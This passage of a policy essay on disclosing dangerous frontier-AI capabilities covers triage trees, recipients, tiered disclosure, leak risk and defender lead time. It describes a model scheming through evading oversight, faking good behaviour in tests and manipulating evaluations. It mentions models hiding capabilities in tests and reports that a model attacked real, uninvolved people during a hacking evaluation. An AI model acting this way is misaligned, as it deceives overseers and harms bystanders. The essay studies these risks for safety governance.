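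Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones according to how close they are to a red line, meaning a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. In simplified form, the model progresses through these abilities:

1. It can reason about itself and about how others can affect it.
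2. It can reason about other people's oversight of it, and about pursuing its own goals covertly.
3. It can reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to evade or weaken oversight.
4. It can lie about its capabilities and fake good behaviour in tests.
5. It can do this even under strong oversight.
6. It can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

The developer would report each ability when its tests first revealed it, before releasing the model. Government AI safety institutes would receive the reports and protect them more strictly as the model approached the red line, classifying them if necessary.

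Companies already use parts of this approach. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic had identified eight simpler steps towards autonomous operation, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. The zoning scheme would replace these separate lists with a shared one and show which skills depend on which.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defends listing the early skills that lead to catastrophe, but it sets out the main objection that researchers understand capabilities too poorly, and capabilities change too fast, for any such list to be accurate or complete. Experts might also never agree on which skills belong on it. The paper replies that companies could agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum more quickly than through a formal standards body, and that trying to trace the steps from early skills to catastrophe would improve their understanding of the threats.

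The zones are probably most useful for ruling out risks. If an ability really is necessary for a dangerous task, a model that lacks it can't yet do that task, and defenders can turn to other risks. But the model may find a method that doesn't require the ability, or a human accomplice or another program may supply it. The earliest zones reveal little, because many harmless models can reason about themselves in some sense, and the coordinator would learn almost nothing from an urgent report on each one. Early-zone results could go into a quarterly summary, with immediate reports reserved for the later zones.

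### A decision tree for capabilities

After receiving a report, the coordinator has to decide what to do with it. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, CISA's decision tree for software flaws, leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw sooner, and "Act" means involving senior leaders and repairing it as soon as possible.

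Capabilities need different questions, because there may be no repair to schedule. A small version of the tree could use three:

- How many people could one misuse plausibly kill: fewer than 10, from 10 to 999, or at least 1,000?
- Could somebody without specialist training make the capability work?
- Could likely attackers get this model, or one as capable, within six months?

| Possible deaths | Both other answers are no | One is yes | Both are yes |
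|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Track | Track | Track* |
| 10 to 999 | Track* | Attend | Act |
| 1,000 or more | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" would now mean looking at the capability again in the next routine report, and "Track*" would mean repeating the test every month. Under "Attend", the lead agency would check the result itself and warn the defenders most at risk. Under "Act", the whole working group would start work immediately, and the coordinator would take the most severe cases to the National Security Council.

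Suppose a developer tests a new model, Model M, against a simulated water-treatment plant. Directed by an expert, the model takes control of the chemical pumps in 6 of 20 attempts; the previous model did so in 1 of 20. Engineers estimate that a real attack could kill several dozen people before the staff noticed. Only an expert can make the attack work, the developer guards the model well, and the nearest rival is about a year behind. Together, these facts give a rating of "Track*".

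Two months later, a contractor connects Model M to a program that plans each step and retries after failures. A novice now succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts, which raises the result to "Attend". Then a rival announces that in four months it will publish an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the result becomes "Act".

Model M hasn't changed since the first report. The risk rose because of a contractor's program and another company's plans, and the original developer might not have known about either. The coordinator therefore has to reopen old reports when circumstances change, and it is well placed to do so because it hears from several companies.

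The tree's result also depends heavily on the estimated number of deaths. If the engineers had expected 1,000 deaths, the first result would have been "Attend" rather than "Track*". A report should therefore state who made the estimate and what they assumed. When unsure of an answer, the analyst could provisionally choose the more serious option and set a date to check it.

### Hard cases

Slow progress can go unreported even when several triggers are in place. Suppose a company's model succeeds at a hacking test 10% of the time, and each of the next six models adds 8 percentage points. The last one succeeds 58% of the time, but none of them has set off a trigger that requires a jump of 20 points or a score of 60%. Comparing each model with the original would set off the 20-point trigger at the third new model, which scores 34%, 24 points above the original. The developer would have to keep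 using the same test, or rerun the original model whenever the test changed.

As the contractor's program showed, a capability may also appear only when someone gives a model extra tools. A report that identifies the model but not the tools may therefore describe the wrong thing. Kolt and colleagues include the testers' tools and fine-tuning methods in their biological example, and other reports should do the same. A major improvement in tools should also trigger a new report, even if the model is old. But an outside programmer may make the improvement without telling the developer, so the coordinator also needs reports from independent researchers.

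Weak tests are dangerous because they can produce a falsely reassuring report. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 5% of attempts, and testers try it 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An attacker who can automate the process might try 100 times, with a better than 99% chance of at least one success. A report of only "no successful attacks" would be accurate but misleading. The report should therefore include the number of attempts and the time experts spent trying to bring out the ability. More attempts won't help if the test contains the wrong tasks or the model deliberately hides what it can do.

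But caution about missing capabilities can lead to too many reports. As a warning, O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, an American reporting service for child sexual abuse material that has had problems managing its reports. Suppose a capability coordinator receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 are serious. If its staff flag 9 of the serious reports as urgent, but also 5% of the rest, they will have about 59 urgent cases, of which only about one in seven will be serious.

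Separate forms for routine and urgent reports and clearer thresholds would reduce the number of reports. Mulani and Whittlestone also recommend that laboratories report to a single body, because repeated requests for the same information may lower the quality of their responses.

### Models used inside the company

A trigger tied to public release never applies to a model that only the developer's staff use. Such a model can still be dangerous, because somebody could steal it or it could act against its operators' wishes. ARI says there is already evidence that internal models can reach dangerous thresholds before the public can use them, so in its blueprint it counts internal use as deployment.

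The internal use of AI to build better AI gets special treatment. ARI's blueprint, published in August 2026, would have the largest developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research and development. The reports would describe how well humans were overseeing the work and include measurements that auditors could check. Developers would report any material change within four business days, and the government would publish only a yearly summary of the combined results. DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) that the group put forward a framework in October that would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in developing new models.

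Automated research differs from the other capabilities in a report because it affects how quickly all of them arrive. ARI considers it the capability most likely to make AI development too fast for any fixed schedule of safety standard reviews. It could also make scheduled warnings late. If automation tripled the speed of a rival's research, a twelve-month gap would close in about four months, and a quarterly report might reach defenders after most of that time had passed.

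The right measurements are hard to choose. The share of a company's code that AI writes is fairly easy to count, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. The time that AI saves on each experiment would show more, but it is harder to audit and comes closer to revealing the training methods that O'Brien and colleagues would leave out of reports. The compute and spending conditions would also exempt a small laboratory that used automated research to reach the frontier cheaply.

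## Who should receive disclosures

A developer that discovers its model can attack water plants could tell a government laboratory, an intelligence agency, its competitors, the water companies or the public. Each could do something useful with the information, but most could also leak or misuse it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. The coordinator therefore has reason to send full reports to very few organisations and to give the others only what they need to act.

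| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs to know | Main risks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian testing bodies, such as CAISI and AISI | Repeat the test; compare models from several developers | Full results, the testers' tools and access to the model without its safeguards | Leaks; accidents during testing |
| Intelligence and security agencies | Judge what hostile states can do; protect government networks; issue technical guidance | Full results on hacking, code-breaking and weapons, and sometimes the model | Offensive use; secret pressure on developers |
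| Sector agencies, such as a health or energy department | Tell operators what to protect; change safety rules | Which systems are at risk, how badly and how soon | Use of a voluntary report to penalise a company |
| Rival developers | Look for the same ability in their own models; improve safeguards | The test and the method that brought out the ability | Commercial advantage; copying |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Patch, disconnect or monitor their systems | What to protect and by when, and sometimes access to the model | Leaks, because there are so many; advantage over competitors left out |
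| Independent evaluators | Check the conclusions of developers and governments | Full results, tools and access to the model | Leaks; dependence on the developers that pay them |
| Allied governments | Add testing capacity; protect their own systems | The same detail as the equivalent agencies at home | Leaks; offensive use; bargaining over access |
| The public | Take precautions; hold companies and officials to account | What the model can do in general terms, how certain this is and what to do | Alerting attackers; panic |

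### Testing bodies and evaluators

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that its staff can measure the underlying ability. But CAISI has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies, an analyst at Georgetown University told Gold (2026) in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. It can probably check a few alarming results thoroughly, but not everything developers send.

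The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of OpenAI's latest models show what a well-funded tester can add. For its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage. AISI had expected the test to last for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Because AISI tests models from several companies, it could also tell that these two were far better at finding routes of attack than Claude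 Mythos Preview had been in April.

Testing a model is itself risky. In July 2026, while taking one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anyone who receives a model along with a report therefore needs a secure place to run it.

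Independent evaluators should also receive disclosures. One example is METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The main advantage of including evaluators is that they can disagree with a government or a developer. If officials hold back a model because of an alarming test, an outside evaluator can check whether the test supports the decision. But many evaluators rely on developers for income and access to models, so they should send their results directly to the body coordinating disclosure rather than through the developer.

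### The NSA's wish for access to all models

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. On 27 August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he gave two reasons: AI is improving so fast that the agency has to acquire it more quickly, and the agency is carrying out the voluntary testing programme the White House ordered in June. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, run it on government computers or use it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba wouldn't say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model.

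The NSA's expertise is a strong argument for including it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models as an attacker would and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidelines for companies. CAISI could have passed on the news but would have struggled to write the guidelines.

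One reason not to disclose everything to the NSA is that the general who leads it also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking operations. In 2026 he set up a task force across both organisations to put commercial AI models on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A former deputy commander said that such tools were becoming essential for attack as well as defence. A developer that reports a hacking ability to get flaws fixed might therefore end up supplying a weapon. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw also has a reason to leave it unfixed. Anthropic has already been in a dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, over limits on the military use of its models.

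The agency may also use what it learns to control developers. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials and companies have handled the encryption findings. The June order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, but if officials can still stop a release in private, a developer has no published standard to appeal to and can't tell whether its rivals are treated the same way.

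The testing programme doesn't cover "all the models" either. In August the White House told developers that it would exclude models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The NSA has a good claim to immediate reports on hacking and code-breaking capabilities, and to other findings when its intelligence could help interpret them. If testing and operations had separate agreements, a developer could agree to have its models tested without supplying them for operations. The US government already has a procedure for weighing the benefits of secretly using a software flaw against those of fixing it, and it needs one for AI capabilities too.

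### Washington before London

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*), and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior US official explained that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

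Anthropic had already left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. When it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only approved US organisations could use the model. British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift", according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. The White House request left both companies to choose between shutting out one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the White House, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

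In public, the British government played down the disagreement. It said it was still working closely with the US government and the companies, but that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone.

The American argument has some merit. If a model can find serious weaknesses in software that US agencies use, every other government that gets the model early could exploit those weaknesses or let the model leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and waiting leaves them less time to repair it. If two countries' testers each need 30 days, testing in sequence also takes 60 days instead of the 30 needed in parallel. And the request kept out an institute with a large budget and proven tests when CAISI was short of staff and computing power. A short head start for repairing a specific American system would be easier to justify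 than a rule covering every model.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. When AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version, so at least one of the two companies is sharing models early again. But the White House made its request informally and seems to have dropped it the same way, so it could easily ask again when a more capable model arrives.

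### Rival developers and the Frontier Model Forum

Competitors are useful recipients because they may be about to release a model with the same ability. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. xAI and the Chinese developers are not part of it.

The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines:

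- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in models, including jailbreaks and tampering with training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and the people behind such attempts;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with making weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous operation.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company may use the information it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing a better evaluation or strengthening its safeguards.

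Outsiders know little about how members have used the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have shared all three kinds of information, but its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, not warnings about particular capabilities. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and hacking. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how members enforce it.

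The best-documented use became public in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation, in which another company trains its own model on their models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Distillation is a security problem because the copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. US officials also estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so the companies had a commercial reason to cooperate too.

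Capability warnings create the opposite commercial incentives. If a company tells its rivals that a new training method has made its model excellent at finding software flaws, they may try the method themselves. The agreement forbids this, but a researcher who has read the warning can hardly forget it when planning the next model. Leaving training methods out of the warning, as O'Brien and colleagues do in their list, reduces this risk, though just knowing that a capability is possible may influence a rival's research.

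The Forum can't replace a coordinator, because its members can improve safeguards but can't patch a hospital's computers. It is exploring ways to share information with governments. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its director argued that officials should strengthen existing channels, such as developers' direct links with CAISI, instead of building new ones. The Forum also warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable for jailbreaks and minor flaws, but a capability serious enough to alert five competitors should almost certainly be reported to the government too.

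### Choosing which operators hear early

Operators of power grids, telephone networks and hospitals repair the systems at risk, and sector agencies can help to reach them. A health department knows which hospitals depend on old equipment and can turn a test result into instructions for them, usually without access to the model. However, many sector agencies are also regulators, so companies may want the protection that Hersman proposes against punitive use of disclosures.

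Developers themselves have mostly decided which operators get early access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees object to leaving this choice to private companies. No developer knows all the equipment that different industries use, so it may overlook an entire sector. A company that gets access can also advertise better security than a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor may never learn why the developer left it out. They propose "Responsible Advanced Access", a public set of rules that would answer five questions:

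- Who is eligible? Organisations should qualify if their disruption would damage national security, the economy or public safety, or if their technology makes them especially likely to produce useful findings. The criteria and application process should be public.
- What must participants do? They should keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share what they learn promptly and coordinate with others in their industry.
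- In what order do they get access? A phased approach would let the earliest participants begin repairs before the capability spreads.
- Who brings them together? Existing government advisory committees, sector agencies and industry councils could do this, but they need a procedure they can repeat.
- Who sets the rules? Somebody has to define misuse, enforce the terms and fix the consequences in advance.

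Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably qualify, so its employees aren't neutral. Their criteria are still better than unexplained private choices, but they favour organisations whose failure would be conspicuous. Meserole is particularly worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences and outdated practices. Skilled attackers may once have ignored them, but automation makes them worth attacking. A town with two water engineers would gain little from access to a frontier model. The company that makes control software for hundreds of such towns could use the model to repair all of their systems, so it should be among the first to get access. Small operators would also need money. The Comcast group recognises that finding flaws faster raises repair costs and suggests that governments may have to help.

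### Tiered disclosure

In tiered disclosure, recipients get different amounts of detail at different times. Take Model M, the imaginary model from the water-plant test, at the point when its rival announces a release in four months. The coordinator might proceed as follows:

1. On the first day, CAISI and CISA receive the full results, the program that improved the model's performance and access to the model itself.
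2. Within a week, the makers of the pump-control software learn which weaknesses the model exploited. The Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water industry's security, gets a summary of the systems at risk and the expected deadline.
3. In the third week, large water companies and the contractors that serve small ones receive instructions for protecting the pumps, without the method of attack.
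4. In the third month, every water company receives the instructions and any available patches.
5. Shortly before the rival's release, the public receives a summary.

At each stage, more people learn of the problem, but most of them get less detail about how to exploit it. The coordinator could also tell the rival on the first day, hoping the rival would delay publication.

Sometimes the instructions reveal the secret. If every water company suddenly disconnects the same type of pump from the internet, an attacker may guess why. The coordinator can include the urgent step in a longer list of routine precautions, but a busy engineer is then more likely to overlook it. One careless recipient can also end the arrangement for everybody, as happened when Chainguard released its PHP repair early. The coordinator therefore needs a rule that all operators get the instructions immediately, whatever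 their tier, if the information leaks or somebody attacks a plant.

The 30-day window in the June order is a simple version of this system, since federal officials get a model before other trusted partners do. The GPT-6.2 Astra tests also had tiers. AISI worked with a version whose hacking safeguards were off, and the prime minister saw its findings before the public did. Ordinary customers got a version with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI required extra vetting for wider access to the model's hacking abilities. But the findings came out two weeks after the model's release, so organisations that depended on public advice received it after customers already had access.

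### Telling the public

Most organisations will never be on a coordinator's list, so a public warning is the only one they will get. After the Zero Energy tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, remove unnecessary internet connections and take offline any old systems they couldn't monitor or repair. A small organisation such as a dentist's office could follow most of this advice without knowing anything about the attack.

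Publicity also lets people judge how companies and officials are using their power. If the NSA delays a model in secret, voters can't tell whether it acted too harshly or too late. Secrecy can also leave legislators unprepared. Meserole told Congress that Mythos's hacking skills had surprised policymakers and the public even though progress was close to its long-term trend. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on a standard programming test a year later, and Mythos scored 93%. Publishing such trends regularly would help people prepare, and attackers would learn very little from them.

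Publishing details of a particular capability is riskier. Attackers learn what to look for, and defenders may be unable to use the information if no fix exists. People may also read too much into a test result. The National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the Zero Energy results didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could escape a capable security team. A developer can also profit from alarming publicity, because a warning that its model is dangerously good at hacking advertises the model.

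OpenAI and Anthropic tried to balance these concerns in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. According to VandeHei, they announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies and officials had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The statement gave organisations a reason to change their encryption sooner.

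The Comcast group's distinction between process and technical detail is useful here. The public can know who receives early warnings, how the coordinator chooses them and when the secrecy ends, while the attack method stays private. The finding itself should normally be made public once defenders have had time to act. For hacking, that could mean a fixed publication date, which the coordinator could postpone only by giving written reasons to an independent reviewer. Biology needs more caution, because households can do almost nothing with the news that a model can design a virus, and it might encourage somebody to try.

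## How much time early disclosure buys, and when it does harm

Tiered disclosure keeps an attack method private for a few months. This helps only if defenders finish their work while attackers still don't know of the capability or can't reach a model that has it, the two conditions O'Brien and colleagues give. Because one careless message can end the secrecy, defenders usually have to finish before attackers can get access to such a model.

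### A simple model of lead time

Three lengths of time decide whether a warning comes early enough:

- d, the reporting delay, runs from the finder's discovery to the day defenders hear of it;
- D is the time defenders then need to protect themselves;
- R is the time from the discovery until people who would misuse the capability have it.

Defenders finish d + D months after the discovery, and the danger begins after R months. The period in which attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready is therefore:

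exposed period = max(0, d + D − R)

The "max" makes the result zero when defenders finish early. Suppose D is 9 months and R is 12. These and the other figures used with the formula below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Report arrives after | Lead time (R − d) | Defenders finish in | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 months | Month 10 | None, with 2 months to spare |
| 6 months | 6 months | Month 15 | 3 months |

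In this example, a delay of up to three months adds no exposure, because defenders need only nine of the twelve months. Each further month of delay adds a month of exposure. If defenders needed 15 months, even a report on the day of discovery would leave them exposed for three months, and every month of delay would add another. Prompt reporting therefore matters most for the capabilities that are hardest to defend against, although it can't eliminate the exposure by itself.

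If defenders get no warning and start work only when attackers already have the capability, the formula gives nine months of exposure, the full time the work takes. Even the report that arrives after six months cuts this to three months.

Nobody knows R in advance, and planning around its average is risky. If R is equally likely to be 6, 12 or 18 months, its average is still 12, but a report after one month leaves an average exposure of about 1.3 months, compared with none if R is exactly 12. This is because defenders are exposed for four months if R is 6, and finishing early in the other two cases doesn't offset that. For a report after six months, the average exposure rises from three months to four.

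D is rarely a single date either. Suppose 800 of 1,000 water companies finish within nine months of a warning and the other 200 need 24 months. If the report comes after one month and R is at month 12, the 800 are ready in time, but the 200 are exposed for 13 months, and attackers will look for them during that time.

### How far behind other models are

For criminals and small groups, R often ends when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and train away its safeguards. In late 2026, the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and trailed the strongest closed models by some months.

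People usually measure that gap from one model's release to another's, but R starts at the discovery, which may come earlier. If a developer discovers a capability two months before release and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, R is eight months. If D is still nine months, a report one month after discovery leaves defenders exposed for two months, and a report after six months leaves them exposed for seven. Even an immediate report would leave them exposed for one month, because D is longer than R. To eliminate the exposure, defenders have to work faster, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of them early use of Claude Mythos Preview to help them do so.

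General test scores can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. An open-weight model may nearly match the best closed models at programming but be well behind them in biology. A state that steals a closed model's weights has its capabilities that day, however far behind open-weight models are. A coordinator should therefore estimate R separately for each capability and each kind of attacker, and plan for the shortest plausible figure when many lives are at risk.

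### What a wider circle costs

Telling more people usually shortens D, because more of them can start work, but it makes a leak more likely. If each recipient again has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

News that a capability exists may prompt rivals to look for the same ability and spies to try to steal the model, though the news alone doesn't give attackers the model. Suppose the report arrives after one month, a leak would cut R from 12 months to 8, and defenders work faster when more of them know about the capability.

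| Recipients | Chance of a leak | D | Exposed period without a leak | Exposed period with a leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 16 months | 5 months | 9 months | 5.4 months |
| 50 | 39% | 9 months | None | 2 months | 0.8 months |
| 200 | 87% | 8 months | None | 1 month | 0.9 months |

The smallest group does worst by far, because most of the people who have to do the work haven't been told. Going from 50 recipients to 200 gains nothing, since it speeds up the defence by only a month and makes a leak likely. Different figures would give a different best size, but the coordinator can still ask whether leaving out a particular organisation would slow the defence or only leave that organisation less well informed.

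### How the PHP secret got out

The assumption that leaks are independent looks weak after the PHP case of October 2026. A self-employed consultant with no connection to any of the organisations involved was the first to post the flaws' catalogue numbers on the Hacker News forum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant wanted to alert others who follow PHP's release schedule and didn't know about the embargo. A contact had said there wasn't one, after hearing the same from somebody else. The news had travelled at least two steps beyond anyone who knew the rules, so more people knew about the flaws than were on the coordinator's list.

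One leak also encourages other people to leak. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes people with privileged knowledge scrambling to break the news first. Akamai sells web security and competes with some of the companies it alludes to, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Once a secret is partly out, a company that stays quiet protects very little and gives up the publicity. The Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may pass information on, isn't legally binding. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended releasing the repair early, saying he had consulted several other researchers and told the group immediately afterwards.

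Because leaks cluster in this way, the formula that assumes independence overstates the chance of any leak and understates how many recipients leak when secrecy fails. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the instructions are clear and each recipient leaks with a probability of 0.1%. In the tenth case the instructions get lost and the probability is 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but with 50 recipients the chance of any leak is about 14%, rather than the 39% the formula gives. When the instructions get lost, four or five recipients leak on average. Repeating the embargo terms on every message may do more good than removing a few names from the list.

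The PHP leak did limited damage partly because it came late, when the fix was ready for release. A leak on the second day would have left PHP websites without a fix for ten weeks.

Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that on 17 October Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on one of its decoy systems, sent through an anonymising network. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The attacker may have heard about them through a leak or found them independently, as OpenAI had.

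A coordinator who receives a second report needs to know whether the first one leaked or someone made the same discovery independently. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) recounts that two teams discovered the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had sat in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for three years. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team assumed that the first had leaked and quickly went public. CERT/CC treats this as a failure of coordination, since both finders, Google and the security firm Codenomicon, had reported privately. If an unconnected laboratory reports an AI capability that the coordinator already knows about, R is probably shorter than the coordinator thought, but secrecy hasn't necessarily failed.

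Defensive work can also reveal an undisclosed flaw. Fastly, which filters web traffic, criticises an unnamed competitor for applying a blocking rule across its network before the PHP flaws were public. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers can send test requests, see which ones the network refuses and work out what the rule is meant to stop. They can then look for routes it doesn't cover.

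The defence was still incomplete after the repair was published. At the time, 73% of PHP installations online were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The PHP team released basic repairs for some of these versions, but mainly for people able to build the software themselves. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed successful attack hit a researcher's decoy server, still running an older version, after the repair was available. In the formula, PHP's 71 days from report to release were only the first part of D.

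### What research on software disclosure adds

The formula treats D as fixed, but a deadline can change how quickly people work. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies the protected period, the time a vendor gets to release a patch before a coordinator publishes the flaw. A vendor bears only part of the harm its customers suffer, so it tends to patch more slowly than is best for society. The coordinator can push the vendor to patch faster by shortening the period, and a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

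This reasoning applies to AI capabilities when the defender is a software company that has other priorities. It applies poorly to a hospital that can't afford new equipment, because a threat to publish won't give it more money. The coordinator also doesn't control R, so it may set a publication date that falls after R and protects nobody.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which users decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily find unknown flaws anyway. AI makes such flaws easier to find, which strengthens the argument for disclosure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that the vulnerability is the flaw itself rather than any particular attack, so keeping an attack secret leaves the system just as weak.

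In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) look at the order of six events rather than their timing: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the flaw, somebody publishes an exploit, and attacks begin. Of the 720 ways to order these events, CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts only 70 as possible. It excludes, for example, any order in which users install a fix before it exists.

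Separating skill from luck in disclosure requires a baseline for what would happen by chance. The model in CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* sets one by assuming that, at each step, every event that could come next is equally likely. Under that assumption, the vendor hears of the flaw before attacks begin 75% of the time. The fix is ready before attacks in about 38% of cases, and users have installed it by then in only 19%. They install it before the public learns of the flaw in fewer than 4%. These percentages follow from the assumption and aren't counts of real cases. Still, warning somebody in time is much easier than having the protection in place in time, and a capability coordinator should judge itself by whether the protection was in place. When Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to measured cases involving many vendors, they found less skilful disclosure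 than data from a single vendor had suggested.

CERT/CC lists 12 preferences about the order of events, such as having a fix before an attack. The PHP case satisfies seven of them if the attempt on Amazon's decoy counts as the first attack, and nine if only a successful attack counts. Neither score reflects the number of victims or the length of the attackers' head start. Chainguard's early release gave attackers a six-hour head start, and one of ten weeks would have scored the same. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* acknowledges that the time between events may matter more than their order. With AI capabilities it usually will, because the lead may last only months and some defences take years.

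### Quick and slow defences

Some defences against hacking can be deployed very quickly. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, the web company Cloudflare had blocking rules ready for the known attack routes and made them available even to non-paying customers. One company could therefore protect many websites before their owners had installed anything.

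In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a virus-design tool, some defences would take much longer than others. The durations in the table below are again illustrative. The table assumes that the report arrives after one month and that R is nine months, the middle of the forecasters' range in the scenario.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the tool to checked users | 1 month | None | Doesn't cover other companies' tools |
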